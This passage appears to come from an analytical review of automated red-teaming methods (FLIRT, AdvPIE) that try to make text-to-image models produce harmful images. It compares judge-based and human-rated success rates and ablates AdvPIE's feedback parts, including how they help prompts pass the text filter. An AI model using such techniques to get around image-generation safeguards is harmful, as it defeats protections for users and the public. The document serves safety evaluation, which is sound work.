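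Two of the three judges were vision-language models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and LLaVA Guard. The third, Google's SafeSearch, mainly detects sexual and violent content and flags images cautiously.

| Target | FLIRT: Gemma | FLIRT: LLaVA Guard | FLIRT: SafeSearch | AdvPIE: Gemma | AdvPIE: LLaVA Guard | AdvPIE: SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 50.06% | 43.36% | 1.31% | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% |
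| FLUX.1-schnell | 49.34% | 40.50% | 0.88% | 58.71% | 49.64% | 1.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 33.26% | 24.14% | 0.08% | 30.45% | 24.73% | 0.11% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 29.97% | 21.14% | 0.58% | 32.52% | 23.61% | 0.59% |
| Stable Diffusion API | 38.27% | 29.00% | 0.54% | 50.45% | 38.00% | 1.15% |

The two safety-trained models are also called Safe Stable Diffusion, but they are different from the four settings in the original FLIRT experiments. Their developers changed the weights through further training. The API is a commercial service, and a prompt passed if the service accepted it.

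On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLIRT's success rate was 38 times as high under Gemma as under SafeSearch. Part of this gap arises because SafeSearch isn't designed to detect spam or political content. The experiment's definition of harm included any content that might influence a political process, so an ordinary campaign scene could count as a success.

FLIRT's success rate varied widely by category. Against the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, with Gemma as the judge, it succeeded with 69.5% of prompts about deception, 67.0% of those about hate and 64.7% of those about spam, but only 12.0% of sexual prompts and 2.2% of violent ones. Just over half of its successes came from the four categories that the original experiments didn't cover.

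The text filter may have caused the low rate for violence. FLIRT's seed prompts describe violence openly, and a red LM that imitates them will write many prompts that the filter rejects. FLIRT might have done better on violence with harmless seeds.

Gemma also supplied AdvPIE's feedback, and apparently the scores for FLIRT. If these searches had mainly exploited Gemma's errors, their success rates should drop more sharply under LLaVA Guard than those of methods that Gemma didn't guide. On FLUX, FLIRT kept 82% of its success rate and AdvPIE 85%. The other two methods, ART and Groot, ran in their original versions and each kept about 72%. On the two safety-trained models, FLIRT kept 71% to 73%, compared with 69% to 81% for ART and Groot. There is therefore no sign that the searches mainly exploited errors specific to Gemma, although Gemma and LLaVA Guard may share some errors.

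These success rates include repeated prompts. FLIRT's rates by category all fit a total of 600 prompts, which is 30 starting prompts times 20 rounds. AdvPIE's don't all fit, since 18.90% of 600 would be 113.4 prompts, so the two searches may have used different totals. The re-test doesn't report unique share or any other measure of diversity, so the number of different successes is unknown.

### Human ratings

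Three trained annotators also rated 220 prompt-image pairs for each method and target. After discussing examples to agree on a standard, they judged whether each prompt looked harmless and whether its image was harmful. The table gives the share of pairs that at least two annotators counted as successes, and the share that at least one did.

| Target | FLIRT: majority | FLIRT: at least one | AdvPIE: majority | AdvPIE: at least one |
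|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 5.0% | 30.5% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 6.0% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 34.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 4.0% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

The raters rarely agreed on which of FLIRT's prompts succeeded. On FLUX, all three raters called a pair a success in only 0.6% of cases, at least two did in 5.0%, and at least one did in 30.5%. If each rater gave one verdict per pair, the average rater counted about 12% of the pairs as successes. If three people each picked 12% of the pairs at random, at least two would pick the same pair in 4% of cases and at least one would in 32%, which is close to the actual results. The human ratings are therefore a weak standard for judging FLIRT's individual successes, even after the discussion of examples.

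It would be wrong to conclude from 49.34% and 5.0% that Gemma was mistaken about nine in ten of FLIRT's successes on FLUX. The two figures differ in several other ways:

- Gemma's figure counts a prompt if any of three images is unsafe, while the annotators rated single images. If the three images were independent, a rate of 49.34% per prompt would correspond to about 20% per image.
- The selection rule for the 220 pairs isn't published. If they are a random sample of all attempts, 5.0% should be compared with those 20%. If they come only from successes, people confirmed just one in twenty.
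- The annotators also judged the prompts. They may have rejected prompts that passed OpenAI's filter but still sounded harmful to a person. Separate figures for prompts and images would show how often this happened.

Comparisons between methods are more reliable, because the annotators rated all methods the same way. AdvPIE had the highest human-rated success on all four open models, including the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, where FLIRT had scored slightly higher with Gemma as the judge.

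FLIRT's lead over ART was less stable. With Gemma as the judge, FLIRT led by 5.5 percentage points on FLUX and by 8.6 on the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1. By majority vote, ART led on both, with 5.5% against 5.0% on FLUX and 6.0% against 4.0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Differences this small could be due to chance in samples of 220, but they don't support the clear advantage FLIRT had under Gemma.

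### Removing parts of AdvPIE's feedback

AdvPIE gives the red LM more feedback than FLIRT does: verdicts with written reasons, a ranked memory of the prompts that produced the most harmful images, and a comparison of the two latest attempts. Another mechanism adjusts the red LM's word choice based on earlier results. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* tests these parts by removing them one at a time, using only sexual content on the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1. Gemma judged the images in the results below. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the success rate among prompts that passed the text filter.

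| Version | Attack success | Passed the text filter | Success among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvPIE | 37.67% | 54.83% | 69% |
| Without written reasons | 30.50% | 47.17% | 65% |
| Without any structured feedback | 27.33% | 48.33% | 57% |
| Without word-choice adjustment | 24.50% | 45.17% | 54% |
| Without guidance (memory and comparison) | 21.83% | 37.83% | 58% |

Removing the guidance signals hurt performance more than removing all structured feedback. The last column suggests that the filter accounts for the difference. Among prompts that passed it, the two versions were about equally successful, at 58% and 57%, but far fewer prompts passed without guidance. A red LM that is told why an image was safe, but has no examples of what worked, may make its wording more explicit.

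The memory probably helps to prevent this, but the test removed it together with the comparison of recent attempts, so their separate effects are unknown. The 5.5-percentage-point gap between the two versions is also uncertain, because it comes from one category on one target, and prompts developed from the same starting point are likely to succeed or fail together.

AdvPIE ranks the successes in its memory by image score, as FLIRT's scoring rule does. It discourages repetition in a separate step, but without a diversity measure, no one can check how well that works. ICER's results raised doubts about how much ranking helps when the memory is large. Running AdvPIE with randomly selected past successes instead of the highest-ranked ones would test this.
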